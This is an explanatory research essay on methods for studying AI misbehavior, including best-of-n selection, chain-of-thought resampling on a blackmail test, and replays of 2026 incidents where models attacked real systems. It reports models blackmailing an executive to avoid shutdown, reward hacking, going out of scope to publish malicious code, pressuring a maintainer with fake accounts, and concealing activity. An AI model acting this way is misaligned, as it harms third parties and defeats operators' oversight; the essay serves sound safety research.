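An investigator can easily mistake the effects of best-of-n selection for the model's own tendency. The judge picks among the model's samples but doesn't influence what the model writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit this way depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws. Suppose one draw in 1,000 exploits a flaw that earns the top score. Users would see the exploit 0.1% of the time with n = 1, 9.5% with n = 100, and 63% with n = 1,000. At n = 1,000, someone who looked only at the returned outputs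 would conclude that the model usually cheats. To measure θ for the model itself, the investigator has to resample with the selection step turned off.

### How many samples to draw

Over-optimization doesn't always happen. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen output follows one of four patterns as n grows. It rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. If it rises and then falls, they can calculate the best n, but only from outputs whose true quality is already known. A developer might get those scores from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use.

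Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain which pattern to expect by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers. When n is small, the answers with the higher average score tend to win. When n is large, the answers with the more widely spread scores win, because they include the most extreme ones. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls. For bell-shaped scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

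n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 draws. If it is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000. A developer would need to know the spreads precisely to set n this way.

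Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs and found that the scores of wrong answers often spread more widely than those of right answers. They propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. It fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treats the higher one as the right answers, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated crossover. With the reward model that suffered most from over-optimization, this improved accuracy on the affected problems and reduced computation. Treating the higher curve as the right answers is reasonable for math, but it would fail if the judge consistently scored bad outputs higher. In that case, stopping early would not help much either.

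The judge's training data also limits how much selection can achieve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an upper limit on the gain that grows with the square root of ln n or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments. It implies that n should grow no faster than M, and that more data raises the limit only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 41%.

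Other researchers change how the system selects an output instead of limiting n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of outputs that look unusual to the judge. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while this version kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a variant that provably avoids reward hacking but, by the paper's own account, may be too conservative in practice. Soft best-of-n picks an output at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be chosen, so that one overrated output doesn't always win. All these methods protect against a bad judge by giving up some of the benefit of a good one, and choosing the right balance usually requires some outputs whose true quality is known.

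### What survives selection

Robots are useful for studying how selection affects safety, because researchers can check the judge's predictions against what would have happened. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short movements at a time for a simulated robot arm. A second simulation predicted the result of each movement and scored it for safety and progress. The team could make this judge perfect or introduce errors, such as misplacing objects by several centimeters.

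| Judge | Movements to choose from | Runs that broke a safety rule | Runs that finished the task safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| Perfect | 75 | 4.5% | 49.8% |
| With errors | 75 | 9.1% | 47.0% |

Even the faulty judges helped slightly more than they hurt overall, but the results were much worse on some tasks. In one task, the arm had to place a banana, and the judge underestimated how strongly the arm would respond. The share of runs that broke a rule rose from 40% to 80% as the number of movements to choose from grew from 5 to 50. The team picked that task to illustrate the problem, and each figure comes from only ten runs.

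Khattar and colleagues then tested a stricter rule, which rejected every movement that the judge predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. On the same saved decisions, the rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. The judge had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no rule that relied on its predictions could have removed them.

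Selection can remove misbehavior only if it is occasional and the judge can recognize it. If an agent deletes logs in 3% of draws and the judge recognizes the deletions, selection nearly eliminates the problem. If the agent deletes logs in every draw, there is no better draw to select. If it presents the deletion as routine maintenance and the judge accepts that description, b equals g and the misbehavior rate doesn't change.

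Selection also changes the mix of bad outputs. Suppose 9% of an agent's samples contain open blunders and 1% contain hidden sabotage. The judge accepts 5% of the blunders, and 90% of both the sabotage and the good work. Before selection, 10% of samples are bad, and one in ten of those is sabotage. After selection, only 1.6% are bad, but two in three of those are sabotage. The system is safer, but the accepted samples overstate how much of the agent's bad behavior is strategic, so an overseer who wants to know what the agent tends to do has to keep the rejected samples too.

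## Resampling from the middle of a model's reasoning

An overseer who counts an agent's outputs can learn how often it deletes logs, but not what in its reasoning led to a deletion. To find that out, the overseer can compare rollouts that start after each successive sentence of the chain of thought. Suppose 100 rollouts from each point give these results:

| Last sentence before the cut | Rollouts that delete the log |
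| --- | --- |
| None (the reasoning has not started) | 20% |
| "The disk is full and the job fails in ten minutes." | 22% |
| "Nobody must find out about the password." | 23% |
| "I'll delete the old log and call it routine clean-up." | 95% |

The third sentence changed the rate by 72 points, compared with one point for the second. Someone who only read this chain of thought would probably blame the second sentence instead, because it states a motive.

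*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) developed the method on math problems and found that sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step changed the final answer more than calculations did. *Thought Branches* (Macar and colleagues) then used the method to study why models commit blackmail in a test.

### Importance and resilience

A rollout that starts just before a sentence may repeat that sentence in slightly different words, in which case it doesn't show what happens without the sentence. Macar and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts in which the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. They use a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how closely two lists match with a score called cosine similarity. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is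 below the median for all pairs of sentences.

The importance of a sentence S is then

importance(S) = D[outcomes with a different sentence in its place ‖ outcomes with S]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If p and q are the probabilities of an outcome without and with the sentence,

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

with the sum running over all outcomes. D is zero if the sentence changes nothing. If the agent deletes the log in 95% of rollouts with the sentence and in 20% of those with a different one, the importance is 1.9. If the two rates are 50% and 52%, it is 0.0008.

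An idea that the researchers remove may also come back a few sentences later, which they measure with a second score, resilience. They resample from the position of sentence S and find the later sentence most similar to S. If the similarity is above the median (τ), the idea has survived, and they resample again from where it came back.

resilience(S) = the number of rounds in a row in which the closest match to S has a similarity above τ

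This procedure also yields rollouts in which nothing resembling S appears from that point on. Macar and colleagues recalculate importance using only those rollouts and call the result "counterfactual++ importance". It estimates what happens when the idea is missing from the rest of the reasoning, not just from one sentence.

### The blackmail study

The scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a stress test in fictional companies. A model called Alex manages a firm's email. Alex reads that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and install a replacement, and that Kyle is having an affair. In the version that Macar and colleagues adapted, the session begins at 4:53 p.m.

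The researchers ran four openly available reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labeled each sentence of reasoning by its function.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance, with the idea gone from the rest of the reasoning, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome that happens about half the time, that is a shift of two to four percentage points. Two sets of 100 rollouts would typically differ by more than that by chance, so the effect is indistinguishable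 from zero. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also hardly changed the blackmail rate.

Planning sentences mattered more, such as the model's decision to email Kyle and make clear that the affair would come out. Sentences that identified the affair as leverage were also harder to remove than talk of survival.

The planning result follows partly from how importance was measured. The second importance score counts a rollout only if no similar sentence appears later, and a rollout that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat. The same bias would exaggerate the importance of self-preservation if models that go on to blackmail also tend to write about survival. The labeling rules would exaggerate it too, because the judge had to label any plan that stressed survival as self-preservation. Self-preservation still scored near zero, which makes this result more reliable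 than the one about planning.

Still, the finding depends on the second score. When the researchers removed each sentence only once, all the categories looked about equally important.

### A stated motive and an unstated cause

Before this study, the blackmail transcripts looked to some readers like evidence of intent. In one, GPT-4.5 began its reasoning with "the explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence" and then drafted the threat. In the legal commentary *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, Salib (2025) argued that if a human extortionist had written this, "any legal factfinder would call it intent, not error". He added that he was not claiming AI systems have true intentions or experiences.

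Macar and colleagues' result weakens the argument that relies on the model's stated motive. If a model blackmails Kyle just as often without the sentence about survival, that sentence poorly explains the blackmail. They suggest it is more a rationalization after the fact.

Salib had a second argument, which the result doesn't rebut. In control versions of the scenario, with no threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone, which is strong evidence that the threat contributes to the blackmail. The two findings are compatible because removing a sentence about the threat from the reasoning leaves the emails in place, and the model can respond to them without writing down why. The experiment therefore shows that a particular kind of sentence has little effect, but it doesn't show that self-preservation has little effect. In the abstract on the conference page, the researchers conclude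 that the sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". In the paper, they call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive, because a model's internal workings may not match its text.

The instructions can also cause the behavior. The prompt tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes a commentator who reported a test suggesting that the self-preserving behavior depended on a single line of the prompt, apparently this one. Macar and colleagues kept the line, so every rollout from the middle of the reasoning contains it, and comparing those rollouts can't reveal its effect. An investigator would have to change the prompt and generate the reasoning again from the beginning.

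Other causes of a model's behavior may never appear in any text. In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts affect how often it blackmails someone. According to IT Brief New Zealand, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it.

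### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

Researchers had often tested chains of thought by inserting a sentence they had written. Macar and colleagues compared inserting sentences with resampling. They chose six messages that might deter blackmail, such as doubt, an ethical concern or a pause to think. For each message, they inserted a sentence written by a person, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled from the same point, without inserting anything, until the model itself wrote a sentence with that meaning.

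The three kinds of imported sentence had little effect on the blackmail rate. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

The difference must come from the wording, because a model continues from the text it is given, and the same words have the same effect whoever wrote them. In one case, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. After its own sentence, "However, that's speculative", it went on to consider writing to the board about the risks of shutting it down. After the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which referred to nothing in particular, it carried on discussing Kyle's keycard. A sentence the model writes for the context may therefore carry more information than a stock phrase, so the two kinds of edit don't express quite the same doubt.

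The advantage also depends on the task. Macar and colleagues checked whether the text immediately after an insertion continued as if the insertion were absent, mentioned it or changed direction.

| Task | Inserted sentence | Ignored | Changed course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Model's own | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Math problems | Handwritten | 9.2% | 64.7% |
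| Math problems | Model's own | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In math, the models ignored their own sentences far more often than the handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

Handwritten edits are also unreliable because newer models sometimes notice them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and then planted reasoning for the option each model normally rejected. Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual answer 49% of the time. In about a quarter of all cases, it went back but, when asked, did not identify the planted text as foreign. An investigator who looked only for complaints about tampering would miss those cases.

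How well an edit fits seems to matter here too. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), models that knew their reasoning contained one irrelevant extra step located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. So when an edit has no effect, the passage may not matter, or the model may have disregarded the edit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates these cases by checking whether the model silently bypasses a planted error, corrects it or carries it forward.

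### Moving reasoning out from under a hint

A hint in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. Macar and colleagues traced how this happens by moving the model's reasoning to a prompt that lacked the hint.

The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 problems on which this hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each problem, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the professor. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and generated 100 continuations each time.

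The share of rollouts with the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing the increase. The word "Wait" often marks a change of mind, and the model wrote it 30% less often when the hint was present. Macar and colleagues call this pattern "nudged reasoning". In their view, the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider, so a monitor that checks for one false sentence may not find any.

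In *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, the blogger intentionallydense repeated the experiment by giving the same reasoning to two smaller models. The blogger also reports that the original 47 problems contained only 38 different questions. On the 28 questions that both studies used, the full chain of thought raised the original model's rate of hinted answers from 30% to 99%. The smaller models' rates rose from 29% to 93% and from 31% to 77% on a slightly larger set.

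But reasoning that led to the right answer was about as persuasive, raising the smaller models' rates of correct answers from 33% to 91% and from 36% to 84%. A model given most of an argument tends to finish it, whether or not a hint influenced the argument. The experiment shows that the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning, but a gradual rise is not a sign of hidden influence, since honest reasoning may produce one too.

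Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, left the hint in the prompt and got a different result. They asked a small Qwen model to judge personal disputes, with and without a hint about the verdict. Without the hint, 58% of its chains of thought contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final verdict. With the hint, only 15% did. The studies don't conflict, because a hint that stays in the prompt pushes every rollout toward the same answer, so no single step changes the probability much. An overseer who resampled only under the original prompt might conclude that the reasoning had little effect on the verdict, and would still not know that the hint was the cause.

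Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Such models almost never cite gender or ethnicity as a reason, but the name changed how often the model made particular remarks, such as that a candidate was overqualified. In a statistical analysis of eight résumés, these differences in remarks accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five.

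### What the measurements require

Du and colleagues object to KL divergence as a measure of importance because a sentence that makes blackmail more likely can get the same score as one that makes it less likely. With six kinds of response, a sentence could also score highly just by turning veiled threats into explicit ones. They prefer the plain difference in the probability of one outcome before and after a step, as in the log-file table.

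They also warn about testing hundreds of sentences separately. If a chain of thought has 200 sentences and none of them matters, a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time will flag about ten. Their method looks for lasting jumps in the rate and counts a step only if it very probably moved the rate by more than ten percentage points. By that standard, fewer than 2% of the steps in a small model's math solutions mattered.

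Reading the text was a poor way to find those steps. In one solution, two sentences both began with "Alternatively" and suggested that the model had made an error. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than chance, but far worse than the best score possible given the noise in the measurements.

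All these methods need outcomes that vary, so they are least informative about misbehavior that occurs most consistently. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and the résumés and hinted questions were also filtered for answers that varied or could be changed. If an agent deletes the log in every rollout, no matter which sentence the resampling starts from, every sentence scores zero, including any that gives the true reason. The few rollouts in which it writes something different are an unreliable basis for comparison.

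The blackmail results also come from one constructed scenario, and small changes to it affect how often models blackmail. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* (2026), a different prompt raised the rate for the model Gemma 3 12B from 28% to 61%. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehavior in the original tests. If a model never blackmails Kyle, there is no blackmail to measure, and what drove four older models may not drive newer ones in other situations. Lynch and colleagues treat written reasoning with caution and judge motives partly by how a model behaves in slightly altered versions of the same situation.

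The method is also limited by the compute it requires. The chains of thought in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts per sentence meant about 14,400 rollouts per chain. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises the same problem and proposes a way to trace links between parts of the reasoning without resampling. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is currently better suited to analyzing reasoning afterward than to monitoring it live.

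Outside researchers often can't resample from the middle of a leading commercial model's reasoning, because the providers don't allow it. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, resampled whole actions instead. They had OpenAI's o3 play an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent, and o3 could cheat or give up points for a legitimate hint. In the runs they examined, o3 became more likely to cheat after it tried to read the opponent's source code, even though the attempt failed and gave it no useful information.

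They resampled only four runs, with 20 rollouts from each point, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They identified the action that made cheating more likely but made no claim about o3's motive. o3 might have been pursuing the highest score from the start, or it might have looked at the code by chance.

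## Replaying real incidents

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each disclosed that Claude models had acted against real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Investigators later replayed the transcripts with changes to find out why the models had gone beyond the exercise.

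Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into a stranger's system after its own target had shut down. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 got into a third party's machine after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic found that incident later and hasn't studied it as closely as the others.

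In a separate test in July 2026, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the internet they could reach was a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that account and said it shouldn't have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. Replaying the incidents can test that explanation separately. If a model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, it should attack less often when the replay includes evidence that the target is real.

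Anthropic trained the models and UK AISI ran one of the tests, so each was partly investigating itself. Both have arranged to share transcripts with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and analyzes incidents. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on any of these incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR in October, but it draws only on Anthropic's August risk report.

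### How Anthropic ran the replays

In its edited replays, Anthropic sampled either the next turn or several turns. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the servers' replies. A grader model then checked whether the harmful action had recurred.

Anthropic lists two main weaknesses. The edits and invented replies can't fully reproduce the original environment, and the model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains its earlier misbehavior. Staff read many of the grader's verdicts but couldn't check them all. They trusted differences between conditions more than absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict should be about equally strict in every condition.

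That argument fails if an edit also affects the grader. Adding evidence that a target is real changes what the model writes, and the model's reasoning may persuade a grader that reads it. Anthropic saw this with one of its monitoring models, which flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But its mistaken account in July came from relying on chains of thought. Researchers could sensibly use replay to test explanations that come from reading the transcript.

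### Mythos 5 and the evidence it set aside

Mythos 5's run lasted about 1,880 actions. Anthropic replayed it from action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added either signs that the internet was real or signs that it was simulated to the output just before each point, and then sampled five turns.

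When the researchers planted signs of a real internet in the replays from action 67, the share in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. In the replays from action 58, the model acted outside that environment between 74% and 89% of the time, whichever signs the researchers planted. In one replay, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation.

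The model's behavior changed far more when Anthropic added one line to the output to say plainly that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

Together, these results suggest that the model would go ahead unless it was certain of doing harm. If it attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have hesitated more when it wrote that the target might be real. And the added line shouldn't have stopped it if it had been willing to attack a target it knew was real. Anthropic calls the behavior reckless, which fits better than "mistaken" or "deliberate".

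Anthropic also tested whether the model kept going mainly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a user message limiting the scope to systems named in the task, then varied how many turns the model took between reading the message and reaching the harmful action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
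| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model could evidently understand and follow the instruction, but a few turns of its own activity weakened the instruction's effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. Momentum also complicates every other replay in the assessment, since a model that starts from action 67 has already taken 66 actions.

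The baseline also depends on how the researchers measured it. Without any edit, Mythos 5 acted outside its environment in about 45% of the five-turn replays from action 67. In another experiment, it went ahead on the next turn in about 77% of samples from that action. In the reminder experiment, which began near its harmful actions, it never stopped without a reminder. None of these experiments measured the misbehavior rate θ for the whole task.

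The evidence that the model made a knowing choice comes mostly from what it said when questioned. Anthropic showed each output from the incident to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the surrounding transcript, and it judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from real systems in about 1% of its actions. So it could recognize signs that a system was real, but mostly didn't while working on the task.

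The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to around 15% by action 250 and later to nearly zero. When the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests that it withheld something from the operators, but the effect is modest and the answers are clustered. In a related comparison, Anthropic noted that more draws on the same actions would add little precision because the draws were so highly correlated.

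Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave a similar hint. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools described the environment as real. They can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Replay makes it very unlikely that Mythos 5's behavior was a fluke and points to a stable tendency to continue. It doesn't establish that the model knew it was attacking real systems, though the early admissions show that it could recognize the risk.

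### A lucky stop and a recurring mistake

The internal research model looked more careful. When its target disappeared, it ran many tests to find out whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Much later, at action 1,238, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

When Anthropic resampled from the point where the model had stopped and let it continue for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of rollouts. The original stop was therefore mostly luck, although someone who read only the transcript might conclude that the model respected a boundary once it saw one. Investigators had chosen that moment because the model stopped there, so the stop was likely to look more typical than it was.

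Whether the model would have stopped later depends on how strongly its successive decisions are correlated, which the replays didn't measure. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 400 about 90% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

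Edited replays showed that the company's name still mattered. When the researchers replaced it with a fictional one, the model never stood down. They also started the model's reasoning with a sentence of their own. The model stood down every time after a sentence saying that the environment was real, and never after one saying that it was simulated. After a neutral sentence, it stood down 14% of the time, more than double the unedited rate. Inserting a sentence may therefore affect the model's behavior whatever the sentence says, which is also a problem in sentence-level resampling.

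The false conclusion about the replica was much less due to chance. The model reached it in 75% of replays of the period when it was testing the internet. Some evidence did support it, such as the absence of a well-known public data store and some implausibly fast replies. But when a separate instance judged the observations one at a time, it took 66% of them as signs of a real internet, compared with 31% in the model's own reasoning during the incident.

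This looks like a systematic, biased error, because the model erred in the direction that let it continue the task. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real targets alone in every replay but then always searched for other targets that might be simulated.

Another set of replays suggests that the task was at least part of the cause. The original instructions gave the model no way to end a broken task without penalty, so Anthropic added one. The model then gave up within four turns in every replay that started when its target went down. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of the replays that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real.

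Some evidence suggests that the model recognized it should stop. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not continue if it were certain that the target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually after arguing that its targets were simulated. But it admitted at least some bias every time the researchers raised the criticism, which is hard to reconcile with a determined effort to deceive them.

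### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described a real website with real users. It told the researchers in 89% of answers that the company it had attacked was real, and it never claimed that the company was simulated. In 75% of answers, it also said that it had permission, apparently because it assumed the company had an arrangement with the organizers.

If that assumption drove the attack, signs that access was forbidden should make a difference, but further proof that the company was real should not. Anthropic tested both predictions.

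| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Took more intrusive actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The age of the business made almost no difference. The notice cut the total from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were only reads. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If there were 48, the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

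Of the three models, Opus 4.7 gave the stated reason that best fits its conduct. It made the same mistake about the same company in four runs, which suggests a recurring error, although the strength of that evidence depends on how many runs there were in total. The replays indicate that the model mistook being able to reach the company for having permission to attack it.

A careful agent would have checked who owned the system and whether it had permission, but Opus 4.7 raised either question in only 1.5% of the replays. When the researchers asked who exactly had authorized it to enter a real company's system, it admitted every time that nobody had. The wording of the question strongly suggests that answer, so the admission is weak evidence that the model knew this before being asked.

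### Putting newer models into old transcripts

Anthropic also gave the three transcripts to models that had not produced them. In samples starting just before Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself about 23% of the time. Mythos 5.1 also did well on the other two transcripts, but Opus 5 almost never declined on the internal research model's transcript.

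This comparison favors the newer models. Each transcript is in the study because one model misbehaved in it, so that model is likely to do worse on it than a model chosen without regard to the incident. Each original model declined at the lowest or nearly the lowest rate on its own transcript. The newer models were also continuing another model's actions, and they had only one turn to respond.

New scenarios avoid both problems. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could only be solved by going out of scope, and did 150 runs. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the systems or the people were fake in some way. Because they were fake, Anthropic can't tell how many of these runs involved biased reasoning and how many involved a correct guess.

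### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. It reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). It examines one of those nine transcripts in depth and reviews the other eight.

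If the 43 runs had been independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. But they weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the task seemed impossible without going out of scope. The 21% observed in that test is therefore a poor estimate of θ.

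Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI replayed the most serious run. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers generated such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, each stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

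Each of ten models went through 225 replays, 25 at each of nine levels ranging from no clarifications to all 16. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the replies, and Claude Opus 5 classified the results.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

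As in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5's behavior changed a great deal in response to an explicit statement but barely in response to evidence. The remaining three attacks are worrying but hard to interpret, because the instruction was in a summary that still contained the plan of attack. A real operator would normally give the instruction in the prompt.

The rate was 9 in 43 in the original runs but 25 in 25 in the replays, probably because they started at different points. The original runs began with a fresh task, whereas the replays began after Mythos 5 had chosen a victim and prepared the code. The researchers had also removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary before the replays, but this should have made an attack less likely, so it can't explain the higher rate.

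The researchers asked Mythos 5 their question in one set of samples and let it continue the task in another, so a run that attacked had not necessarily considered the question. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions shows that it could make the right judgment, but not that it had done so in the runs where it attacked.

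The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between their answers and their actions was clear in just three of them, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues' best evidence of biased reasoning comes from the models' explanations. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, about 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers found no equally bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real.

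As its attack went on, Mythos 5 also said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers found this by questioning it after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. They had Opus 5 check whether new evidence could explain the change. Opus 5 judged that the evidence Mythos 5 had seen went against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, was neutral in six and supported a link in only one. Opus 5 was also one of the models under test, and related models tend to share errors, so a human check of those 25 judgments would have been useful.

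Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. The replays fit this explanation better than chance or a simple misunderstanding. In the original incident, the model also acted more deliberately when someone publicly challenged its code, editing its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Here the model took detection into account, as in strategic misbehavior, but it was still pursuing the task it had been given.

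To see whether the behavior was limited to one transcript, the team ran 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
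| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
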